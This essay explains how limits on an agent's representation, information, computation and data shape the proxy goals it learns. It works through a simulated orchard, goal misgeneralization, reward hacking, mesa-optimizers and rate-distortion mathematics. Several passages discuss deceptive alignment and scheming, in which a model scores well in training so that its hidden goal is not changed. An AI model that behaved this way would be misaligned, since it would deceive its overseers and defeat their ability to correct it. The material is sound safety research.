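# How capacity limits shape the proxy goals that learned agents adopt

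## What are proxy goals, and in what ways is an agent's capacity limited?

A proxy goal is a goal that a trained artificial agent pursues although its designers intended a different one, and that did about as well as the intended goal during training. In machine learning, engineers mostly do not write an agent's behaviour by hand. They build a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers in small steps so that the network's outputs score better on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward that the agent collects by acting in an environment. This kind of training selects for good scores without specifying a goal in the network, and several goals may earn nearly the same score in the situations that came up in training. Which of them the agent adopts may depend on how much it can store, take in, work out and learn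 from.

Suppose a team trains an agent to forage in a simulated orchard. The agent gains a point for eating a ripe fruit, loses a point for eating an unripe one, and gets nothing for leaving a fruit alone. Half the fruit is ripe. Nine in ten ripe fruits are red, and nine in ten unripe fruits are green. Smell and firmness together show whether a fruit is ripe, but combining them takes more work than seeing its colour. An agent that eats exactly the ripe fruit averages 0.5 points per fruit it meets, and one that eats exactly the red fruit averages 0.4. In a second orchard, where colour is unrelated to ripeness, the first agent still averages 0.5 and the second averages zero.

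The training signal is the reward or loss (a penalty for errors) that training uses to select an agent's behaviour, in this case the points. The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue, whether or not the signal captures it, and here that is eating ripe fruit. The learned goal is the objective that best describes what the trained agent pursues, including in new situations. If that objective is eating red fruit, it is a proxy goal, because it differs from the intended goal but matched it well enough in training.

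"Well enough" covers two different cases. If every ripe fruit had been red and every unripe one green, the two goals would have earned the same points. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and might afterwards head for red objects in a maze whose doors are blue. In the orchard the match is imperfect, so the red-eater misses a tenth of a point per fruit, and training keeps some pressure on it to improve. Whether the agent can respond to that pressure depends on its capacity.

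### When the signal is right, and when it is not

The red-eater's designers correctly rewarded ripe fruit, but the agent learned a different goal. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations even though its training signal was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) demonstrates it in a three-dimensional game where an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, a partner that knows the order moves through the same world, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the rewards it was getting.

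The definition covers only competent behaviour. When the same researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a failure of capability, and a comparatively harmless one, since an agent that stands still or moves at random in this game usually scores 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model still has the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They count an ability as present if a little extra tuning would bring it out, and they call this test provisional.

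Reward hacking starts from a faulty signal. Suppose the orchard team couldn't measure ripeness and rewarded the agent using a colour sensor instead. The agent would then be rewarded for eating unripe red fruit, or for shining a red lamp on green fruit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward and a true reward as a hackable pair if they rank some two policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders. Its example is a robot in a house with three equally important rooms. If the owner rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable.

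Such safe cases are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only when one of them is constant. They acknowledge that this standard is very strict, because a single badly ranked pair of policies is enough to fail it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward more loosely, as one that correlates with the true reward under the behaviour of some starting policy. Hard optimisation can then break the correlation.

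"Proxy" refers to the signal in reward hacking and to the agent's own goal in goal misgeneralization. The difference matters in practice because perfecting the ripeness sensor would prevent the lamp trick but would not fix an agent that learned the goal "red" from correctly awarded points.

Outside toy worlds, it can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The report classifies this as a badly specified goal, but a similar result could come from a faultless training signal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns from always-true labels to judge whether computer code is correct. The agent may learn to predict correctness, or to predict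 what the human engineer would say. Both fit the training data perfectly, and they differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

### What it means for a network to have a goal

An agent's goal can be defined behaviourally as the objective that best predicts its choices. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system: as a device, by listing which output follows which input, or as an agent, by naming a function that it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses this comparison to define misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in a new environment while its path through that environment is, on average, more probable under the agent description than under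 the device description. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour can be viewed as doing some task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a related test that psychologists use to tell goals from habits. An experimenter lets a rat learn where the water is in a maze and then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, that counts as evidence of a goal. By this test, an orchard agent has the goal of eating red fruit if it reroutes to wherever red fruit now hangs, and a habit if it keeps walking to a bush that no longer has any. Behaviour doesn't determine the exact reward values, because doubling every reward changes no choice. Abel and Ho therefore take the meaning of a reward function to be the preferences it expresses.

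On a stricter, internal reading, a network has a goal only if it represents an objective and uses it to choose its actions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people optimised the bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't optimise for anything. They reserve "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, and they call a trained model of this kind a mesa-optimizer. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a somewhat wider notion, on which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. They treat how far existing networks do this as an open question.

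Both readings have problems. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze is pursuing this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and find no general way to choose between finer and coarser descriptions. In a maze with no cheese, wandering is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. Even if much of this is right, we can still make the comparison that matters for proxy goals. If the orchard agent has only ever met red fruit, perhaps nothing settles whether it is pursuing red fruit or red round things. But we can find out whether "red" predicts its choices better than "ripe" by offering it a few ripe green fruits.

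Lack of skill can also hide an agent's goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B move through text-based grids to a goal square. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The better probe identified around 70% of the cells. An average of 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but had an inaccurate representation of the grid. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. The researchers conjecture that this is because keys mean progress in so many games.

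This is useful evidence about what the model represents, but it doesn't show that the model has an internal objective. A probe that finds the goal square shows only that the model encodes a location. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity at single layers, its moves did not change. They saw an effect only when they intervened across all layers at once, and they leave open whether the encoded location causes the model's moves.

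Which reading an experiment can support therefore depends on its design. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and evidence of this kind supports the behavioural reading. Experiments on image classifiers support a weaker claim, because a classifier that sorts by colour does not pursue anything, and applying the result to agents is an inference. The internal reading holds by construction when researchers write a reward into an agent that plans with it. Theorems about limited decision-makers usually assume a utility function and derive the behaviour, so a further step is needed to apply them to the question of which goal training produces. The claim that a network conceals its goal, or would search for new ways to reach it, requires the internal reading,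 which good or bad behaviour alone cannot establish.

### Four limits on capacity

An agent's capacity can be limited in several ways. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) separates three limits on human minds: limited time, and therefore limited data; limited computation; and limited communication between brains. Each limit poses a different problem and calls for different mathematics. For instance, limited data calls for a theory of inference, while limited computation calls for a theory of how best to allocate it. A slightly different division is more useful for artificial agents.

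The first limit is on what the network can represent. A very small network may have no setting of its weights that combines smell and firmness correctly, however long it trains, even though it can easily represent "red".

A second limit is how much information about the situation can influence the agent's actions. The orchard agent may register ripeness accurately in its network and still bite the wrong fruit, because the link from there to its jaws is noisy.

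A third limit is how much the agent can compute before it has to act. If working out whether a fruit is ripe takes ten steps and the agent has to bite or move on after three, it may have to rely on colour alone.

The last limit is data. An agent trained on twenty fruits may never have seen a ripe green one. Variety matters as well as quantity, since a million fruits would be no more help in separating ripeness from redness if all the ripe ones were red and none of the unripe ones were. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was normally at the far end of every training level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin.

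An agent can have plenty of one kind of capacity and little of another. Griffiths gives the example of a computer that uses a gigantic lookup table to solve a Rubik's cube from any position in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers take around 50, but their method fits in a short booklet. Relaxing one limit may have no effect on a proxy goal that another limit keeps in place. For example, doubling the size of the network does not add ripe green fruit to its training data, and adding that fruit would not help a network that cannot combine smell with firmness.

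### Measuring information in bits

The limit on information is usually measured in bits. In the theory set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), one bit is the amount of information a two-position switch can store, or equivalently the amount one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Ten such switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint positions and store ten bits.

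Entropy measures uncertainty in the same unit. For a question whose answer is yes with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Half the orchard's fruit is ripe, so before the agent has seen anything the entropy of ripeness is H(0.5) = 1 bit per fruit. Now it sees the colour. If the fruit is red, the chance that it is ripe rises to 0.9; if green, it falls to 0.1. Either way the remaining entropy is

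H(0.9) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits.

Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. The mutual information between colour and ripeness is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

A cue that is right nine times in ten supplies only a little over half the information. Shannon explains why with a telegraph-like channel that gets one symbol in a hundred wrong. The channel loses 0.081 bits per symbol, about eight times the error rate, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. A channel that is wrong half the time conveys nothing, even though half its symbols arrive correctly, because a coin toss would do as well. The measure also does not depend on what the information is about. A bit about ripeness counts the same as a bit about the shape of the leaves, although only one of them earns points.

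An agent's rate is the mutual information between its situation and its actions. The red-eater bites or leaves each fruit according to colour, and since red and green are equally common, its rate is 1 bit per fruit. An agent that decides strictly by ripeness also has a rate of 1 bit per fruit, so a cap on the rate does not by itself favour the proxy goal, unless smell and firmness reach the agent through a narrower channel than colour does. If colour is the easier cue to use in this orchard, that is because extracting it takes a smaller network or fewer steps.

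## Why would an agent trained on the right signal settle on a proxy?

Training changes an agent according to what it does, whatever goal lies behind the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues write this down for a mesa-optimizer, on the assumption that it acts optimally by its own objective:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

In these formulas, θ is the network's weights, π_θ is the policy they produce, O_base is the training signal, O_mesa is the learned goal, and E is an average over situations. Training searches for the weights whose policy scores best on the training signal. The learned goal affects that score only through the policy, so two networks with the same policy get the same score even if their goals differ.

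Suppose that in training an agent is rewarded when a lamp is lit, and the only way to light it is to press a button, which always turns it on ten seconds later. An agent that pursues lit lamps and an agent that pursues button presses will both press the button as often as they can. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the training data contain enough information to tell the two goals apart, because the reward arrives ten seconds after the press and so must be for the lamp. But training compares only the agents' outputs, which are identical. More training of the same kind would not help, though a few episodes with a second light switch might.

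*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the same reason why the learned objective may not match the training loss: the two only have to agree on the training data. This limit on data explains how a proxy can survive training, but not why training would arrive at it. To explain that, Hubinger and colleagues appeal to limits on what the agent can compute and represent. Most of their arguments are informal, and they call the work speculative.

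### How a goal can match the signal only in training

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer with a proxy goal "pseudo-aligned". They describe three forms of this, mostly using cleaning robots.

In proxy alignment, the robot pursues something causally linked to the signal. It might try to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, which makes the floors clean. After training, it might scatter the dust again so that it can sweep more. Or it might try to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It would then clean the floor to get dust, but might switch to the soil in a potted plant once it discovers it. More generally, some third thing that the robot can bring about may increase both the proxy and the signal.

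In approximate alignment, the robot's objective is nearly the same function as the signal, with some error because the network has to represent that objective internally.

In suboptimality alignment, the robot's goal differs from its designers', but a flaw in its reasoning keeps its behaviour good. For example, it might aim to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believe that cleaning destroys dirt. It will clean well until it learns that the dirt still exists. A robot might also know only a simple way to achieve its goal, which happens to suit its designers, and later think of a complicated way that does not. In both cases, relaxing a limit on the agent's information or computation makes its behaviour worse.

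### Saving work at run time

An agent that pursues the signal itself has to work out which actions serve it in each situation. Training can do some of this work in advance by giving the agent a goal that is easier to act on, which helps because the agent's computation is limited. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation. Their example is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but gave them a direct dislike of pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

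Suppose that in the orchard, judging a fruit by colour takes one step, judging it by smell and firmness takes ten, and walking to the next fruit takes two. In 1,200 steps, an agent that checks smell and firmness gets through 100 fruits and earns 50 points. The red-eater gets through 400 fruits and earns 160 points, even counting its mistakes. A correct signal would therefore select the red-eater, although the red-eater would earn nothing in an orchard where colour is unrelated to ripeness.

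The proxy has to track the signal fairly reliably for this to work, but Hubinger and colleagues note that even an imperfect proxy may be worth using if it leaves the agent more computation for planning. They expect the pressure to use proxies to be greater in complex environments, where a proxy can save more computation and there are more proxies to choose from.

However, an agent with the intended goal could be just as fast as the red-eater if it aimed for ripe fruit and had a built-in assumption that red fruit is ripe. Hubinger and colleagues allow for something like this in a footnote: training may put information about the signal into the agent's expectations instead of its objective. The two agents would behave differently only after biting into some hard red fruit, when the one with the assumption could revise it and the one with the goal would have no reason to change. So pre-computation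 gives a good reason to expect limited agents to use cues that are easy to detect, and a weaker reason to expect those cues to become their goals. Formal models of evolved preferences give more exact conditions under which a built-in goal is the better choice.

The evolutionary example also needs care. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger warned that thinking too much about humans can easily lead us astray, since humans are not machine-learning models. A more recent essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that AI would kill everyone, for supporting their thesis with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence.

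### Objectives that the network cannot represent

If a network is too small to represent the signal's objective, it can at best approximate that objective. This argument is the most secure, because a network cannot have a goal that it cannot represent, but it is also the least informative, because we can't use it to predict which approximation the network will adopt. Hubinger and colleagues add that the harder an objective is to represent, the more we might expect an approximation, even where an exact version is possible. They call a larger capacity "both a blessing and a curse", because it reduces the approximation error but also makes training more likely to find a mesa-optimizer.

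A network large enough to learn the intended goal may still learn it late. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts each weight given the current values of the others, so a new component helps only if the components it depends on already exist. Suppose neither smell nor firmness is informative alone. Then a smell detector doesn't raise the orchard agent's reward until the agent also has a firmness detector and a way to combine the two, whereas a colour detector raises it immediately. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a mesa-optimizer to become competent at pursuing proxies first, and then possibly better aligned. On this account, stopping training early would have much the same effect as using a network that is too small.

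### Why a proxy may be shorter to specify

The compression argument is that training favours goals that take few bits to specify, both because a network has a limited size and because training tends to find simple functions even when the network could represent complicated ones. Many more objectives fit the training data than match the training signal everywhere, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that several objectives that match it only on the training data will usually be simpler than any that match it everywhere.

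Suppose some code uses 10 bits for the goal "eat red fruit" and 20 for "eat ripe fruit". A common way to model a preference for simplicity is to give a goal of L bits the weight 2^−L. If both goals fitted the data equally well, this weighting would favour "red" by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

Designers can try to remove a short proxy by adding training situations in which it differs from the signal. But if the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe, up to 2²⁰ − 1 (about a million) descriptions are shorter, and each further bit doubles that number. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that ruling out every shorter goal gets exponentially harder as the signal becomes more complex. This is a worst case, because one example can count against many goals at once. For instance, a single ripe green fruit is evidence against every goal that would lead the agent to leave it alone.

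Evolution is a poor guide to how strong this pressure is in neural networks. Early humans could not observe DNA, so a goal about genes would have required an innate model of DNA, while a goal about food or pain could be short because it relates directly to the senses. Evolution also had to specify the whole brain through DNA, and this bottleneck favours compact designs. Gradient descent instead sets every weight directly, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that current deep learning has no such bottleneck.

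### The dispute over counting goals

The compression argument relies partly on the claim that there are more proxies than faithful goals. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes this kind of counting argument. Its main target is an argument set out in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) that training may well produce schemers (models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power) because so many different goals would motivate scheming.

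Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. In it, a network is trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems with 19,999 possible answers each, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the examples perfectly. Almost all of these get most of the other sums wrong. If counting functions were a good way to predict what a network learns, the network would fail on new sums, and larger networks would do worse because they can represent more of the bad functions. But networks do learn to add, and wider ones usually generalise better. Training can also produce the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data.

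They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random line is then drawn across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole area inside the circle.

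Defenders of counting arguments answer that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. One commenter below their essay argues for counting the networks that implement a function instead of the functions themselves, because a simpler function has more networks that implement it. For example, if every program is 30 bits long, a rule that needs 10 bits leaves 20 free, so about a million programs implement it. A rule that needs 20 bits leaves 10 free, so only 1,024 programs do. Addition is a short rule, so on this count the network should learn to add.

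This answers the parody, but it turns the counting argument into the compression argument, with the same odds of about 1,024 to 1. A reviewer in the exchange asks what counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. The reply is that under any reasonable weighting, most weight falls on goals people would not want. The reviewer objects that similar reasoning would seem to rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants, yet both work. The reviewer also cites the CoinRun agent, which learned from a few altered levels to pursue the coin, although countless odd goals must have fitted those levels too.

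The reviewer is right about ordinary proxies, which have to score well in training. Schemers are a harder case because a sufficiently capable one would give the right answers whatever its goal was, so the training data would do little to narrow down its goals. One of the defenders concedes that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if such scheming is not a realistic possibility.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* says that counts still provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how people actually train systems. It compares them to arguing that intelligent animals won't have legs because most of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would produce it without legs. Natural selection has nevertheless produced many clever animals with legs. To predict whether the orchard agent will learn "red" or "ripe", we need to know what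 is easy for its training process to find.

Belrose and Pope make a similar objection to simplicity. A short description makes a goal more likely only if the code gives short descriptions to likely goals, and we can't tell whether it does from our intuition about which goals sound simple. Hubinger doesn't claim to know the right code either. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he says that the choice between models that behave alike in training depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others, and that these biases are poorly understood. Experiments on simplicity bias can measure some of them directly.

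### When the agent can refer to the signal cheaply

An agent may not need to encode its goal in full. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish internalising the signal's objective, which means building a complete version of it into the agent's goal, from pointing to a model of the objective that the agent already has. Suppose the orchard agent were built on a language model that had read about fruit, farming and robot training. It would already represent "red", "ripe" and perhaps "what my training rewards". Picking out one of a million stored concepts takes about 20 bits, whichever concept it is, so the ten-bit advantage of "red" over "ripe" could disappear.

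Demski (2021) makes a related point in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* about models of rich data such as text. A model that predicts what people write already has to describe much of the world, including agents who have goals and make plans. It may therefore need few or no extra bits to have a goal of its own or to represent the process that trains it.

Demski concludes from this that a preference for short descriptions will not reliably rule out harmful mesa-optimizers. The information that lets an agent adopt the signal as its goal also makes deceptive alignment simpler to describe. In deceptive alignment, an agent keeps another goal and scores well on the signal so that training will not change that goal. Hubinger and colleagues argue that both kinds of agent can be shorter to describe than one that has internalised the objective, because both can fill in the details from their surroundings.

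People disagree about whether training more easily produces a model aligned by pointing or a deceptive one. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent) argues that few models would be aligned by pointing, because pointing robustly at the right thing is difficult. A commenter replies that an aligned model only has to understand the signal's goal and point at it, while a deceptive one also needs a long-run goal and an awareness of its situation, at around the same time or earlier. Neither side offers measurements.

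If a model already represents its training process, its goal can refer to that representation with little extra capacity. This weakens the compression argument most for large models that learn about the world before they acquire a goal. A small network that starts from scratch and learns to find red fruit within its first few thousand attempts has no such representation to refer to.

### Short agents and fast agents

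Penalties on description length and on running time can favour different agents. The table below compares three possible orchard agents, using invented figures. The last column adds the two penalties using Levin complexity, as Demski describes it, where doubling the running time adds as much as one extra bit of description.

| Agent | Description length (bits) | Steps per fruit | Length + log₂(steps) |
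|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eats red fruit | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| Has a complete rule for ripeness built in | 1,000 | 10 | 1,003 |
| Works out what its training rewarded, then does that | 900 | 10,000 | 913 |

Two of the agents judge ripeness correctly. A penalty on length favours the one that works out its goal, and a penalty on time favours the one with the built-in rule. The combined measure favours the same agent as the length penalty in this example because it counts time only logarithmically. The red-eater is both the shortest and the fastest agent, so its only disadvantage is that it makes mistakes.

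The same trade-off affects whether the agent searches at all. A general method for solving mazes takes fewer bits than a list of every turn through one long maze. A strong enough preference for short programs could therefore produce an agent that can solve any maze, even if training contained only one. But search takes time, so under a time penalty it may be better for training to do the searching and leave the agent with finished heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Demski reports that Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy have since proposed counterexamples.

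Variety in training matters too. In a toy model from the 2019 paper, training has P bits of optimisation power, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It spends f(x) bits on building an agent that can apply x bits of search in any situation. It spreads the rest over N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The best choice of x maximises

(P − f(x))/N + x.

In a model from "Risks from Learned Optimization", training has P bits of optimization power to divide between tuning the agent's behavior for each of N types of situation and building an agent that does its own search. Search that contributes x bits in every situation takes f(x) bits to build. Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x. If N is below 10, search is not worth building. If N is 20, putting all 1,000 bits into search is best, because it gives 100 bits per situation instead of 50. The paper acknowledges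 that the model is crude, but it suggests that varied training, which helps to expose proxies, also makes the agent more likely to search for ways to achieve an objective of its own.

*Institutional AI* (2026) still uses the compression argument for search, and lists it among three pressures that make mesa-optimizers "likely in capable systems". The original paper was less confident, and left open whether advanced systems would contain them. In the 2021 interview, Hubinger guessed that most systems of the time did not contain mesa-optimizers.

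### Pressure towards heuristics

Hubinger and colleagues say that a time penalty makes mesa-optimizers less likely to arise, but makes any that do arise more likely to pursue a proxy. In a comment on *The Inner Alignment Problem* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the forum version of that part of their paper, Rohin Shah suggested that any pressure towards heuristics has both effects. His examples were time penalties, simplicity bias and the range of algorithms that a network can implement.

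Hubinger agreed with this as a general takeaway but doubted that it always holds. He said that building a search procedure into the agent by hand seems to help with both problems, and that a wider range of algorithms probably makes some kinds of mismatch better and others worse. Simplicity bias doesn't fit Shah's pattern well either. It favours compact search as well as compact proxies, according to the paper, so it could make both problems worse.

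Shah's pattern is still somewhat reassuring about systems that plan cleverly towards the wrong goal, since a tight limit on running time makes them less likely, but it is less reassuring about proxies in general. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman systems to keep relying on local heuristics to some extent, because minds with limited resources often do better that way in environments they know. In his example, a bond trader's rules of thumb beat explicit reasoning about every trade but would fail in the cryptocurrency market. The red-eater could fail in the same way without any search or internal objective.

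## What does a limit on information do to an agent's choices?

The economic theory of rational inattention gives an exact account of what happens when an agent's rate, the information that its actions carry about its situation, is limited. It uses the same mathematics as rate-distortion theory in engineering. The theory penalises the agent for using information and derives its best behaviour for each size of penalty. In the orchard example, it implies that an agent limited only in information should make more mistakes about ripeness, but should not start going by colour.

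### A price on departing from the default

An antelope that considered every possible escape route would be eaten before it had finished. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use this example to motivate a model in which thinking has a cost. The agent starts from a default policy p₀(a), the probability with which it would take each action a if it did no thinking at all. It ends with a policy q(a), which it chooses to maximise

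F[q] = Σₐ q(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σₐ q(a) ln(q(a)/p₀(a)).

U(a) is the utility of action a, so the first sum is expected utility. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p₀. It is zero if the agent sticks to its default, and it grows as the agent concentrates on actions that the default makes unlikely. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Each nat reduces the objective by 1/β units of utility, so a larger β means a smaller penalty for information.

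In physics, a free energy combines an energy with an entropy term. F has the same form, so the rule of maximising F is called the free-energy principle of bounded rationality. Despite the similar name, it is different from Karl Friston's Free Energy Principle, a theory of the brain. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, explain that Friston's version minimises a mismatch between trial beliefs and a reference model, and doesn't start from a trade-off between utility and information processing.

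The best policy is

q*(a) = p₀(a) e^(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σₐ p₀(a) e^(βU(a)).

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the utility, which gives U(a) = (1/β)[ln(q*(a)/p₀(a)) + ln Z]. Substituting this into F gives

F[q] = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*. So q* is the unique best policy, and its value minus the information penalty is (1/β) ln Z.

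When β is close to zero, every exponential is close to 1, so the agent keeps to its default. When β is very large, the agent almost always picks the action with the highest utility, provided that the default gives that action some probability. In between, the agent chooses partly at random, and each extra point of utility multiplies an action's odds by e^β.

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down one's options: it depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is higher for less probable sets of options. They prove that only a multiple of −ln p has all three properties. For example, narrowing eight equally likely options down to one takes three halvings, so it has three times the cost of narrowing two down to one. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), they had already derived the same trade-off from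 similar assumptions about gains in utility.

Ortega and Braun argue that an agent with limited resources doesn't have to reason about its limits, so it can choose roughly according to q* even if finding q* is harder than finding the best action. It can try options at random, keep the best so far, and stop when it runs out of resources. In their example, an agent draws balls numbered from 1 to 10 out of an urn, with a penalty of 0.02 per draw, and does best to stop after about 35. They treat β as the equivalent of the number of draws, and prove that the difference between q* and the distribution produced by random search shrinks exponentially as that number grows. This proof gives their argument less support than it may seem, because with many draws both methods almost always end up with the best option anyway. Gottwald and Braun suggest reading the trade-off as an "as if" description, which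 an observer can apply to an agent that never calculates a KL divergence, and this is also the natural reading for a trained network.

### Many situations and one default

The orchard agent meets many situations. Call a situation x and its probability p(x). The agent now has a policy q(a|x) for each situation, but one default for all of them. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, ask which default is best on average. Let p(a) be how often the agent takes action a overall. Its average cost then splits into two parts:

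Σₓ p(x) KL(q(·|x) ‖ p₀) = I(X;A) + KL(p ‖ p₀).

The second part vanishes if the default matches the agent's overall habits, so that is the best default. What remains is the mutual information between situations and actions, which is the agent's rate. The agent therefore maximises

E[U(X,A)] − (1/β) I(X;A),

and its best policy is

q(a|x) = p(a) e^(βU(x,a)) / Z(x).

Rate-distortion theory solves this problem for lossy compression, where an engineer wants to lose as little as possible while sending few bits. Here the distortion is the utility the agent loses by acting on compressed information. A hard cap on the rate leads to the same solutions as a penalty on it, since each cap corresponds to some value of β.

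The solution is circular, because the policy depends on the overall habits p(a) and the habits depend on the policy. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm gets round this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with any default that gives every action a positive probability.
2. In each situation, multiply each action's default probability by e^(βU(x,a)), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
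3. Average these policies over all situations, weighted by p(x), and use the result as the new default.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure converges to the best solution, but Leibfried and Braun (2016), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out two practical drawbacks. The algorithm has to store a policy for every situation, and it requires the utility of every action in every situation, whereas a reinforcement learner observes only the utility of the actions it tries. Genewein and Braun's account also omits the resources needed to find the default.

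They illustrate the trade-off with two equally likely tasks. One action is worth 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and a compromise is worth 0.7 in both. At β = 100, the agent picks the best action for each task. At β = 1, it always picks the compromise. By the formula, an agent that used only the two specialised actions would score ln((e + 1)/2) ≈ 0.62 after the penalty for information, while the compromise scores 0.7 and needs no information. The switch happens at a penalty of about 0.55 per nat. Someone who watched only the limited agent might think it valued the compromise for its own sake, but its utilities have not changed, and it returns to the specialised actions once the penalty is low enough.

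### Four fruits

Suppose the orchard now has four equally common kinds of fruit, worth +4, +1, −1 and −4 points if eaten and nothing if left. A perfectly informed agent eats only the first two kinds and averages (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 points per fruit it encounters.

Let β be 0.5, so that a nat costs 2 points and a bit costs about 1.39. The gains and losses are symmetrical, so the best default is to eat half the time. The probability of eating a +4 fruit is then

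e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88,

and the probability of eating a +1 fruit is

e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.62.

By symmetry, the agent correctly leaves 88% of the −4 fruits and 62% of the −1 fruits. It averages 0.82 points per fruit at a rate of about 0.26 bits per fruit. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds this solution even from a poor start. If the initial default is to eat 90% of the time, the next three defaults are 83%, 75% and 68%, and later ones keep falling towards 50%.

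| β | Price per bit (points) | Correct on ±4 fruits | Correct on ±1 fruits | Rate (bits) | Points per fruit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 6.93 | 60% | 52% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 88% | 62% | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.35 | over 99.9% | 88% | 0.73 | 1.19 |
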